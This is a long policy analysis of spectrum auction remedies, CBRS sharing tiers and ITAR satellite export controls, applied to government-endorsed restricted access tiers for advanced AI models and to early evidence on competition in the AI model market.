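An auction gives a license to the bidder that values it most. That is usually the company that would use it best, but an established company may also want to keep the license away from a rival. The antitrust division of the Department of Justice (2013) distinguished a license's "use value" from its "foreclosure value", which is the profit a company protects by denying the frequency to a rival. Customers get nothing from foreclosure value.

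Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, give a formula for the most an incumbent would bid. Suppose one company holds all M existing licenses in a market, and the government auctions one more. Each license earns π(1) if the company remains alone and π(2) if a second company enters. The incumbent will pay up to the difference between its total profit if it wins and its total profit if it loses:

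V = (M + 1) × π(1) − M × π(2)

In an invented example, an incumbent holds three licenses. Each earns $100 million if the incumbent has no rival and $60 million if it has one. An entrant with a better network would earn $90 million from a new license.

| | Incumbent wins | Entrant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit on its three old licenses | $300 million | $180 million |
| Profit on the new license | $100 million | $90 million (to the entrant) |
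| Incumbent's total, before paying for the license | $400 million | $180 million |

The incumbent will bid up to $220 million, which combines the $100 million it would earn from the new license with $120 million in foreclosure value. The entrant will bid no more than $90 million. The incumbent therefore wins for slightly over $90 million, even though the entrant would earn 50% more per license than the incumbent if the two competed ($90 million versus $60 million). Customers lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

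Under this formula, the incumbent's advantage also grows with its size. With six old licenses instead of three, its foreclosure value would be $240 million.

Cramton and colleagues add that an entrant who expects to lose won't bid if taking part costs anything. The incumbent may then get the license for the minimum price, which reduces both revenue and competition. But a government that cares mostly about revenue may not mind foreclosure, because selling a monopoly can raise much more than selling licenses to several competitors.

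The same incumbent might also use the spectrum more efficiently. It already has towers and customers, and the Justice Department accepted that doubling a carrier's spectrum can more than double its capacity in some conditions. But the benefits taper off as holdings grow, and the department warned that a carrier might leave some of its spectrum unused solely to keep it from rivals.

### The fight over the Justice Department's advice

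The department was advising the FCC on how to treat the four national carriers of the time. The two largest, AT&T and Verizon, held 78% of the frequencies below 1 gigahertz, which travel farther and pass through walls better than higher ones. Sprint and T-Mobile had almost none. The department recommended that the FCC set clear rules before each auction to give the smaller carriers a chance to buy low frequencies. It expected the smaller carriers to make the best use of new spectrum, unless there was compelling evidence that the largest carriers were using what they had efficiently and still needed more.

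AT&T's general counsel told the FCC that such rules would "rig" the next auction in favor of Sprint and T-Mobile, according to Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. TV Technology's *T-Mobile and DOJ Refuse to Define "Foreclosure Value"* accused the Justice Department of asking the FCC to manipulate the industry's structure.

The department defined foreclosure value, but measuring it is much harder. An outsider would need to know what the incumbent expected to earn with and without a new rival, and can't tell from a high bid whether the bidder wants to use the spectrum or keep it from rivals. The department therefore argued from incentives in a concentrated market rather than from proof that a carrier had bought a particular license to block someone. It had some evidence that carriers exaggerate their need for spectrum. AT&T and T-Mobile had defended their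 proposed merger partly by saying they had few other ways to deal with spectrum shortages. After abandoning it in 2011, both found ways to expand their newest networks further than they had said was possible.

### Caps on holdings

One remedy is to limit how much spectrum a company can hold in one area. Before the big auctions of the mid-1990s, the FCC set the limit at 45 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum. The existing cellular companies already had 25 MHz each in their home areas, so they couldn't buy the largest new licenses there, which were for 30 MHz. They could buy them elsewhere, which let an incumbent in one city enter another as a new competitor. Cramton and colleagues consider the cap a success.

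A cap helps only if there are more licenses than incumbents. In Germany's 1999 auction, the existing companies split the licenses among themselves at low prices, and no new company entered. The results of the European auctions for third-generation (3G) mobile licenses soon afterward varied.

| Country | Existing operators | Licenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5, one reserved for a newcomer | 5 operators |
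| Netherlands | 5 | 5 | 5 operators |
| Switzerland | 4 | 4 | Newcomers allied with incumbents before the bidding, and prices were very low |
| Germany | 4 | Enough for 4 to 6 winners | 6 winners, of which 4 survived |
| Austria | Not given | Enough for 6 winners | 6 winners, of which 4 survived |

Germany and Austria got two more operators than their markets could support. Cramton and colleagues conclude that economies of scale may undo a regulator's efforts to create more competitors. Regulators can also undo their own rules, as when the FCC allowed each bidder only one of the two US satellite radio licenses but later let the two winners merge.

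### Licenses reserved for newcomers

A regulator can instead bar incumbents from bidding for certain licenses. In the example above, several entrants like the first would bid the price up to about $90 million. The government would receive about as much as it did from the incumbent, and a second company would enter the market.

The FCC's best-known attempt to reserve licenses for smaller companies went badly. In 1996 it set aside a group of mobile licenses, the C block, for companies with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. They could pay 10% at the start and the rest over ten years, which let them bid more money than they had. The top three bidders went bankrupt and the fourth missed its down payment. These four accounted for about 75% of the roughly $10 billion that companies had bid.

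The largest of them, NextWave, had bid $4.2 billion. The FCC canceled its licenses and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no right to do so while NextWave was in bankruptcy. NextWave eventually gave back 75% of its licenses and sold the rest to Verizon for $3 billion. The public went without most of this spectrum for almost ten years, and one of the country's largest carriers got some of the spectrum the FCC had reserved for small firms.

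Rogers, Bell and Telus had 97% of Canada's mobile market, according to the telecommunications news site Fierce Network. The government announced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government Opts for More Competition in the Wireless Sector* (2007) that it would reserve 40 of the 105 MHz in its 2008 auction for new entrants. Before the sale, Crandall and Ingraham predicted in *The Adverse Economic Effects of Spectrum Set-Asides* that the policy was more likely to attract uneconomic entrants than a viable new company.

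The auction raised C$4.25 billion. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, used the actual bids to estimate what each license was worth to each company, and found that revenue would have been about 10%, or roughly C$425 million, higher without the reserved licenses. The consultancy NERA found that revenue was 138% above the average predicted value, and argued that the reserved licenses had distorted prices by creating opportunities for arbitrage. Both could be right because the studies use different benchmarks, but Telus commissioned NERA's study.

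Every part of Canada got at least one new entrant. Fierce Network lists six companies that bought reserved spectrum, which they could not resell to an incumbent until 2014.

| Entrant in 2008 | Background | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Videotron | Cable company | Built a network in Quebec, later expanded |
| Eastlink | Cable company | Built a regional network |
| Shaw | Cable company | Dropped its original plan, later bought Wind |
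| Wind Mobile | New company | Bought by Shaw, then by Videotron |
| Mobilicity | New company | Bought by Rogers |
| Public Mobile | New company | Bought by Telus |

None of the three new companies survived on its own, and incumbents bought two of them. The entrants that lasted were cable companies, which already had customers, cables and income from another business. Crandall and Ingraham were therefore right about only some of the entrants. It is also unclear how much customers gained. The Montreal Economic Institute's *The State of Competition in Canada’s Telecommunications Industry* (2014) argued that there was little to fix because Canadians were already paying about average prices for a rich country, but that doesn't show what prices would have been without the entrants.

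### Discounts for small bidders

The third remedy is a bidding credit, a discount for a favored type of bidder. A company with a 25% credit that wins with a bid of $100 million pays $75 million. In the earlier example, the credit would let the entrant bid up to $120 million, of which it would pay $90 million. The incumbent would still win, but it would pay $120 million instead of $90 million. The entrant would need a credit of more than 59% to beat the incumbent's limit of $220 million.

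Small credits can thus make foreclosure more expensive without preventing it. They may also help less than they seem to, because favored bidders compete with each other and bid up prices, offsetting the discount. In one FCC auction, small businesses with a 25% credit paid slightly more, even after the discount, than companies without a credit paid for similar licenses.

A discount for small businesses also gives large companies a reason to look small. Cramton and colleagues describe two small companies backed by larger ones, Alaska Native Wireless and Salmon PCS, that some people saw as fronts. When the FCC tightened its rules on who controlled a bidder, fewer small businesses took part. Cramton and colleagues conclude that credits for small businesses had no major effect on competition. One reason may be that small businesses and new entrants are not always the same companies. The long-distance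 phone company MCI was huge when it considered bidding in the first mobile auctions, but it would have been new to the wireless business.

In a later case, frequencies sat idle for years. Affiliates of the satellite television company DISH won licenses in an auction that ended in 2015, but defaulted on licenses after a problem with their bidding credits, according to LexBlog, a legal news site. The FCC started to resell about 200 licenses from that band in June 2026. *FCC Kicks Off AWS-3 Auction For 200 Spectrum Licenses* (Jacobson, 2026) reported that they cover markets including New York, Chicago and Boston, and had "laid fallow for more than a decade".

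### A radio band with three tiers

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) is a US radio band that already has government-set tiers of access. It covers 150 MHz that the Navy uses for radar. In 2012 the FCC proposed letting others share it, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*.

| Tier | Who is in it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent access | Mainly Navy radar | Protection from everyone else |
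| Priority access | Winners of a county license at auction | Protection from the lowest tier |
| General access | Anyone with approved equipment | Free use of whatever is available, with no protection |

Each radio reports its location to an automated spectrum access system, which assigns it a channel and a maximum power. If Navy radar starts up nearby, the system moves the other radios off the radar's frequencies. Private companies run these systems under FCC rules.

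The rules make it hard to use a license against rivals. According to the FCC, each county has seven priority licenses of 10 MHz each, and no company can hold more than four. Together, the seven licenses cover less than half of the band. General users can also use any priority channel that its holder leaves idle, so a company can't keep others out by buying a license and not using it.

The 2020 auction for these licenses attracted many small companies. The FCC's *Auction of Priority Access Licenses for the 3550-3650 MHz Band* lists 271 qualified bidders, of which 228 (84%) won at least one license. They bought 20,625 of the 22,631 licenses for about $4.6 billion, according to Advanced Television's *FCC announces mid-band auction winners* (2020). More than 70% of the first companies to receive their licenses had a credit for small or rural businesses, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC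 Announces First Priority Access Licenses Grants in 3.5 GHz Band*.

The auction looks much more concentrated when measured by dollars bid. Verizon bid $1.89 billion, or 41% of the total, and Wetterhorn Wireless, a DISH company, bid another $913 million. An auction can therefore have many winners even when a few companies buy most of the valuable licenses.

Most people who use the band never bought a license. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) describes an analysis that found 96.3% of the band's radios in the free tier in July 2026. Users include a BMW factory in South Carolina, a small Texas school district and a Marine Corps logistics base. The figure counts radios rather than traffic and comes from only one manager's data, but a government survey in 2024 found nearly the same share.

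The market for managing CBRS spectrum has become concentrated too. Federated Wireless had about 85% of it in June 2026, and Google will leave it in June 2027 (Neenan 2026, *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*). A manager that doesn't compete with its users has little reason to favor any of them, but it could still charge them more if they had no other manager to switch to.

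The free tier also has no guaranteed future. In *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band*, the FCC asked in 2024 for comments on changing the rules, including whether to allow stronger signals. These would help companies that want to cover large areas from a few towers but could drown out low-power networks. A July 2025 law also requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and doesn't exempt this band, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power*. An earlier version of the bill would have protected the band from mobile carriers, but senators removed that language, according to New America's *BEAD Bets Big on CBRS and 6 GHz Bands*.

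Users are opposing higher power limits in the band. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band*, says that higher power could cut data speeds at some factories a thousandfold. Lujan and Fischer (2026), senators from different parties, asked the FCC in March to keep the current rules and power levels, citing more than 422,000 active radios. Small users probably have a better chance of defending a tier they already use than of persuading officials to create one.

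### Why AI models are scarce for a different reason

Two security firms can use the same AI model at once without interfering with each other. Computing power can run short, but a developer can buy more of it. Access to a restricted model is scarce because the developer or the government withholds it.

Some spectrum remedies therefore make little sense for AI. A cap on holdings would do nothing, because a trusted partner doesn't use up a share of the model. Reserving places on a list for start-ups would help only if someone had already limited the number of places.

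Foreclosure value still applies to AI access, and firms may find it easier to act on. A phone company that wants to block a rival has to outbid it, which cost the incumbent at least $90 million in the example. A trusted partner only has to lobby to keep the rival off the list, and no public bid shows how much it values being one of the few with access.

Auctioning places on the list would make partners pay for that advantage, but it would be a poor way to choose defenders. A bank might outbid a water utility, and a criminal with a front company might outbid both. Someone has to judge which applicants can be trusted, so an AI list will always resemble the old hearings to some extent.

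The automated manager is also difficult to copy for AI access. It can apply the same rule to everyone because it mainly checks a physical fact, whether one signal will disturb another, while deciding whether a firm with ten employees will keep a dangerous model safe requires judgment. General users of the shared band also get the same frequencies as license holders, though without protection from interference, whereas firms outside an AI tier get a weaker model.

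Cramton and colleagues think that releasing more spectrum, sooner, helps competition more than caps, reserved licenses or bidding credits. For AI, the equivalent is to admit more firms or shorten the period of restricted access. This would be physically easy because a model, unlike spectrum, has no fixed number of channels. The main limit is that each additional firm adds a risk of misuse or leaks.

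## Do controls send business abroad? ITAR and the satellite industry

Export controls can send business abroad because a foreign buyer who finds American products too much trouble can often buy something similar elsewhere. American spectrum rules don't have this effect, since phone customers need a network where they live. American satellite makers faced this problem from 1999 to 2014, when the US government regulated ordinary commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control exports of military goods and know-how. Milder rules applied just before that period and have applied to most commercial satellites since, so comparing the periods comes close to an experiment on how strict controls affect competition.

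### A cheap registration and an expensive rulebook

Anyone in the business of making, exporting, temporarily importing or brokering military goods or services has to register with the State Department, according to its proposal to raise the registration fees (State Department, 2024). Companies that never export also have to register and pay the basic fee (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2024). The fees rose in January 2025 for the first time since 2008, and *State Department Finalizes ITAR Registration Fee Increases* (Stagg, Friedman and McAllister, 2024) lists the new amounts.

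| Registrant | Yearly fee |
|---|---|
| New, or received no approvals in the past year | $3,000 |
| Received one to five approvals | $4,000 |
| Received more than five | $4,000, plus $1,100 for each approval after the fifth |

A company with 25 approvals in a year therefore pays $26,000. Newcomers still paid $3,000 in February 2026 under the State Department's *Registration fees* rule, about 1% of the lowest cost estimate GAO heard for a FedRAMP approval. According to Learn Export Compliance, a training firm, roughly 14,000 organizations have registered, and they file about 38,000 license applications a year. Registration alone probably keeps few companies out.

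The main burden starts when a registered company deals with foreigners. An American satellite maker needed a technical assistance agreement, which is State Department permission to share know-how, before its engineers could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, while a European competitor could start those discussions at once. The average wait for an agreement grew from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which used a Commerce Department survey of 202 space businesses. According to The Space Review, the American company also needed approval to discuss the satellite with insurers, most of them in London, to ship it to a foreign launch site, and to get help from foreign ground operators.

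A US official had to attend meetings with some customers, and companies had to give 45 days' notice. One company told the laboratory that paying for the monitoring could cost over $300,000, enough to lose the contract.

Hiring foreign engineers was difficult too. One large company said that each one needed an export license, special training and an escort, and that it had to write a control plan and alter its building and computer network. As a result, it seldom hired foreigners. Controls also applied to American parts abroad, so a European company that put one in its satellite needed US permission to sell the satellite to a third country.

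Mistakes could be expensive. In 2003 Hughes Electronics and Boeing's satellite division agreed to pay $32 million to settle 123 charges, according to SpaceNews. Most companies never faced such a case, but the risk gave them a reason to turn down doubtful orders.

### Market share before and after 1999

According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), the US government has treated commercial satellites as military goods for most of the time since 1976. In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Congress moved them back to the State Department's US Munitions List, effective March 1999, and most came off that list again in November 2014.

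The American share of the market fell after 1999 on all three of the Air Force laboratory's measures. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the main type American companies export.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
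| The same, geostationary only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The first column covers 1996 to 1998 for revenue and 1994 to 1998 for launches. Europe's share of all commercial communications satellites launched rose from 9% to 23% between the first and last periods.

Most studies that blame ITAR end their data there. Hoffner continued the series and found that the American share of revenue was returning to its old level by 2009. In 2013, while satellites were still on the Munitions List, the share reached 69%.

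### Who paid for compliance

The laboratory grouped companies by their place in the supply chain, which roughly matches their size. Prime contractors sell finished satellites, launches or services. Subcontractors make major components, and the lowest tier supplies simpler parts and materials.

| | Prime contractors | Subcontractors | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with space sales under $5 million | 15% | 26% | 49% |
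| Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales, 2006 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Share of the industry's foreign sales, 2006 | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| Share of the industry's compliance costs, 2003–2006 | 57% | 29% | 14% |

As a share of foreign sales, the lowest-tier suppliers spent seven times as much on compliance as the prime contractors did. Trebbi and colleagues found the opposite for American regulation in general, where the smallest firms carry the lightest burden.

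Even these figures probably understate the effect on small companies, because they leave out the sales lost by firms that gave up exporting. About half of the businesses surveyed didn't export, and most of these were small. Some made products only for the US military, but the controls deterred others from exporting. Of all the companies surveyed, 16% said they had decided not to apply for licenses in the future.

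Officials refused only about 1% of license applications, but the companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, mainly because licenses took so long. The losses equaled about 17% of their foreign sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) found much the same in a larger survey. Of 995 organizations that used the export control system, 35% said they had lost sales between 2009 and 2012, and about two-thirds of those put their losses below $2 million. Confusion about the rules contributed to the problem. One large company found them so hard to decipher that it refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier, although the customer said the magnets weren't controlled. A small company said it would be "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries.

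Many small companies left the licensing to their larger customers. This saved them the cost of learning the rules, but it also let those customers decide whether the parts reached foreign buyers.

### Satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts under US control. A buyer could launch one on a Chinese rocket or resell it without US permission. About a third of the American businesses in the 2007 study said such products had affected them. Some reported that the European Space Agency had told European companies to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for the development of substitutes.

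The satellites were less successful than their marketing. The first launched in April 2005, when the American share of revenue had already been falling for years. Thales Alenia Space, which took over the line, had dropped it by 2013. Hoffner also describes a State Department investigation that found the most profitable model had contained American parts all along. Several American suppliers, including the New York company Aeroflex, had sold Thales the parts without licenses.

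The lasting damage was probably to companies that make parts. In the 2014 survey, 257 respondents said the controls had encouraged foreign customers to avoid American products or design them out of their systems, and 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. A European customer that has paid a local firm to develop a replacement has little reason to switch back when the rules change. Some American companies had licensed their own designs to foreign manufacturers to stay in business, knowing that this would create competitors.

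### How much of the decline did the rule cause?

The highest estimate comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers. It blamed the 1999 change for $20.8 billion in lost satellite business over ten years, or about $2 billion a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. American satellite revenue fell by about $2.4 billion a year between the late 1990s and 2002–2006, so if the association is right, the change caused nearly all of that decline. Its estimate is also more than three times the $588 million a year that companies reported losing in the 2007 study, which covered all space products.

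The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* also presents the law as having helped foreign rivals take market share from American manufacturers. An early study estimated that the law cost California's satellite makers $1.2 billion in 2000 alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. But part of the study's evidence was a drop in their orders for geostationary satellites from 16 in 1998 to 13 in 2000, and a difference of three orders could easily be chance.

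By contrast, Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, found little quantitative evidence that the controls had hurt American prime contractors. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, and built their own database of satellite sales. In that database, the American share of geostationary sales fell from 68% to 58% after 1999, but the share was highly volatile, rising from 37% in 2005 to 75% in 2006.

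Their strongest evidence comes from individual customers. Telesat, a Canadian operator, had bought 15 American satellites before 1999. It then bought its next three from a European company and told the American seller that export controls were the reason. It was the only major customer they found that had left for good. Arabsat said ITAR kept it from buying American satellites, but it had never bought one. Eutelsat had always bought European satellites.

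Other factors can explain much of the decline. The late 1990s were unusually good for American manufacturers because they were building large fleets of low-orbit satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, which both later went bankrupt. If only geostationary satellites are counted, the American share of launches fell by 10 percentage points rather than 19. A general slump in demand is a weaker explanation, since worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue averaged about $10 billion a year both before the change and in 2002–2006.

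The dollar was also strong around 2000, which made American satellites more expensive abroad, and it then fell against the euro for most of the decade. Manufacturers record a satellite's revenue when it launches, usually at least three years after the order, so many satellites launched in 2002–2006 were ordered when the dollar was strong, and many launched in 2009–2013 were ordered when it was weak. The exchange rate could help explain both the fall and the recovery, whereas ITAR can't explain the recovery.

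The delay between order and launch also undermines the comparison. Hoffner points out that many of the satellites launched in the supposedly unregulated years of 1996–1998 had been ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were still under ITAR. Similarly, many satellites launched in 1999–2001 were ordered under the milder rules, yet the American share fell by 11 points in those years.

European government support is harder to separate from the rule. Two large European companies had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before Congress acted, and Europe had its own military and economic reasons to build satellites. But if the European Space Agency paid for some products to avoid ITAR, those subsidies were partly an effect of the rule.

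Judging by the companies' own figures, ITAR seems to have caused a minority of the decline. The companies reported losing $588 million a year, about a quarter of the fall in American satellite revenue. Some of those sales might have gone to Europe even without ITAR, but the figure also leaves out contracts that companies never tried to win. Van Atta and colleagues warned that the longest delays were too recent to appear in their data, and that the damage might be irreversible by the time it did appear.

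### The security case

Congress acted because of how two satellite makers responded to Chinese rocket failures. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by Hughes, and in February 1996 another destroyed one built by Loral. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm that China had fixed the problem, so Loral led a review committee that included Hughes engineers. *China* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, describes allegations that the companies shared their findings with China without US government approval.

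The findings mattered because several of China's Long March satellite launchers used a version of a nuclear-capable intercontinental missile as their first stage. Advice that made the launchers more reliable might therefore improve the missile too. The Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause of the 1996 failure. At least three classified studies reportedly found that US national security had suffered.

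Loral denied giving China any significant technology. It said Chinese engineers had themselves traced the failure to a bad solder joint and the committee had merely agreed with them. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, which would fit either account. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002.

The sharing of rocket data was a good reason to control help with foreign launches, but a weaker one for treating every commercial satellite and part as a weapon. Companies already needed a license to give that kind of help, and the government penalized them for giving it without one. The new law did help close off one source of contact between American and Chinese engineers. In late 2003 Kan reported that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000, though separate US sanctions also contributed to this.

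There is little sign that the controls held back China's space program. Van Atta and colleagues wrote that the policy had failed if its aim was to keep China behind the state of the art. China was planning to build all 16 of its forthcoming satellites itself. Van Atta and colleagues also thought the controls had probably encouraged other governments to develop their own industries. Hoffner, writing 12 years later, still listed the controls' effect on China's progress as a question for research.

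The government eventually reached a similar view of ordinary satellites. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that controlling them as weapons was "not effective in protecting U.S. national security" because other countries sold equivalents. The departments still wanted some controls, warning that a country with little experience in space could use commercial satellites to build basic military communications or jamming systems. They recommended moving ordinary satellites to the Commerce Department's list and keeping military satellites, the best imaging satellites and help with foreign launches on the stricter weapons list.

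Officials could not make that change themselves because Congress had taken away the president's power to move satellites off the list. The president could still move almost anything else that had become widely available. The satellites stayed on the list until a new law took effect in November 2014, more than two years after the departments' report.

### Since 2014

If ITAR had been the main cause of the decline, the American share should have risen after the change. It is hard to tell whether it did, because American manufacturers now build huge numbers of small, cheap satellites, which makes the 2025 figures hard to compare with those from 2013. US companies made 83% of the commercially purchased satellites launched in 2025 but earned only 47% of manufacturing revenue, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *News & Resources* (2026). On those figures, the average foreign satellite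 brought in more than five times as much as the average American one.

The reform moved satellites to a milder list, but American companies still couldn't sell satellites or parts to China, even inside a foreign product. Customers who wanted Chinese launches had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, and the reform changed nothing for them.

The biggest recent loosening of ITAR applies to two allies, Australia and the United Kingdom. Since September 2024, companies have been able to send many military goods and much know-how among the three countries without a license. The final version of the exemption took effect on December 30, 2025, under the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). American exporters need a valid registration, so the $3,000 registration fee now allows them to do much more than it used to. Companies in the other two countries have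 to join a list of "Authorized Users" and accept its compliance conditions, and over 700 organizations have done so.

The exemption doesn't cover items on an Excluded Technology List, so it would not apply to about 18% of the license requests for the two countries. Exporters generally still need approval to send goods on anywhere else, though the final rule added an exemption for supporting the three countries' armed forces. The list of Authorized Users resembles an AI access tier, but an organization can read the conditions before it applies, and an American company can apply for a normal license to supply an organization that isn't on the list.

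### What carries over to AI

Export controls can protect large domestic companies from small domestic rivals while exposing all of them to foreign competition. In the satellite industry, the prime contractors gained little from this protection, because most of the small companies sold them parts instead of competing with them. A small AI security firm, by contrast, may compete directly with an established company such as CrowdStrike, so a similar gap in compliance costs between them would help the larger firm.

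Rules about foreign staff could have a similar effect. If a ban on foreign nationals like the one in the June 2026 directive became permanent, a large security company could assign its American employees to the restricted model and its foreign ones to other work. A firm with ten engineers, three of them foreign, might have to do without the model.

Foreign AI customers could also leave U.S. suppliers faster than satellite customers did. Satellite orders take years to fill, and a customer that wants a substitute part may have to pay someone to design it. A business using an AI model through an online service can often switch within days, for example to a Chinese open-weight model. Officials would therefore have little time to loosen a restriction before customers left, whereas Congress took 15 years to reverse its decision on satellites.

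## What the AI tiers have done to competition so far

The first AI tier that the US government clearly endorsed, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, opened on June 26, 2026, so the evidence covers little more than five months. AI customers can switch faster than satellite buyers could, and some figures on AI use come out weekly, but most of these figures describe the model market. Much less is known about the firms that build products on the models, even though the lists affect these firms most directly.

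### What a review costs a developer

A government review can keep a newcomer out of the model market only if it adds a lot to the newcomer's other costs. Training a model costs between $1 million and $400 million, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026), a study of prices and competition among companies that sell access to AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $340 million. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost about $5.4 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

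Nobody appears to have published the cost of a review. The unpublished framework reportedly requires a secure environment, access logs and staff. If these cost a developer $3 million, a hypothetical figure, they would add less than 1% to the cost of GPT-4.5 but 56% to the cost of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek would not have to pay, however, because the framework exempts open models. The expense could deter only a newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply and kept its model closed, which is rare.

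Delay is probably the larger burden. According to Mosk, Anthropic released three Opus models in 2026, on February 5, April 16 and May 28, which are 70 and 42 days apart. A full 30-day review would have taken up 43% of the first interval and 71% of the second, unless Anthropic had overlapped it with its own final testing. But the delay affects the leading developers, which gives a developer a few months behind them time to catch up.

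Officials can also hold up one company but not its rivals, as they did with Anthropic in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Although this could look like Amazon using officials against a competitor, since it sells its own AI models, Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown.

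Computing power is a much bigger obstacle than the review. In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop, a company that will use AI to automate scientific experiments. Its investors include Google's parent company, Alphabet, which will also supply computing for at least the first year, according to Nolan. Even some of the field's best-known researchers relied on an incumbent's computers to start a rival business.

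### Shares and prices

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Du calculated the HHI for companies that sell access to AI models.

| | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |
| DeepSeek's share | 0% | 13% |
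| Share of the four largest companies | About 95% | 81% |
| HHI | 4,558 | 2,086 |

The market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, which set the threshold at a score of 1,800. Du calls it moderately concentrated because its score is now below 2,500. The figures end in March 2026, before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, so they are only a baseline for judging the tiers.

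Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, tracks which AI companies its American customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of them paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% paid OpenAI. By August, Anthropic's figure had risen to 43.8%, according to Ramp's letter *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Anthropic gained more than nine percentage points over a period in which the Commerce Department had forced its two newest models off the market. Its older Opus models stayed on sale, which probably helped. Ramp's letter also described the adoption of Fable 5 as mediocre and customers' growing use of cheaper models as a threat to the model companies.

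That growth is easiest to see on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. It counts usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The number of companies running models for its customers rose from 78 to 131, and the average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November. Part of that fall came from a shift toward automated agents, which reread the same text many times, because sellers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed.

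Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. The big American developers have kept most of the revenue there despite losing most of the token volume. These shares imply that a token from a closed model costs roughly seven to ten times as much as one from an open model.

Prices have also risen at the top of the market, where the access tiers apply. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Higher prices can indicate entrenchment, but Fable 5 was also a better model.

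### Kimi K3 and other new competitors

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which it presented as an open model. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the full index cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 took about twice as long to produce each token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares Kimi K3's effect on share prices with that of an earlier Chinese model.

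Investors reacted at once, and the biggest losers were other Chinese AI developers.

| Company | Price change, July 15 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −6.5% |
| Meta | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −4.6% |
| Anthropic (futures) | −1.8% |
| Microsoft | −0.5% |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, because neither company had listed its shares. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, thinks investors saw Kimi K3 as one more supplier at the existing price. That would hurt companies that sell little except a model. Large American developers also have computing capacity, software built around their models, and contracts that hold them responsible when something goes wrong. Investors were also reacting to company earnings, a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the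 United States and Iran, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of Kimi K3.

Later events support Taboga's explanation. Within days, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index.

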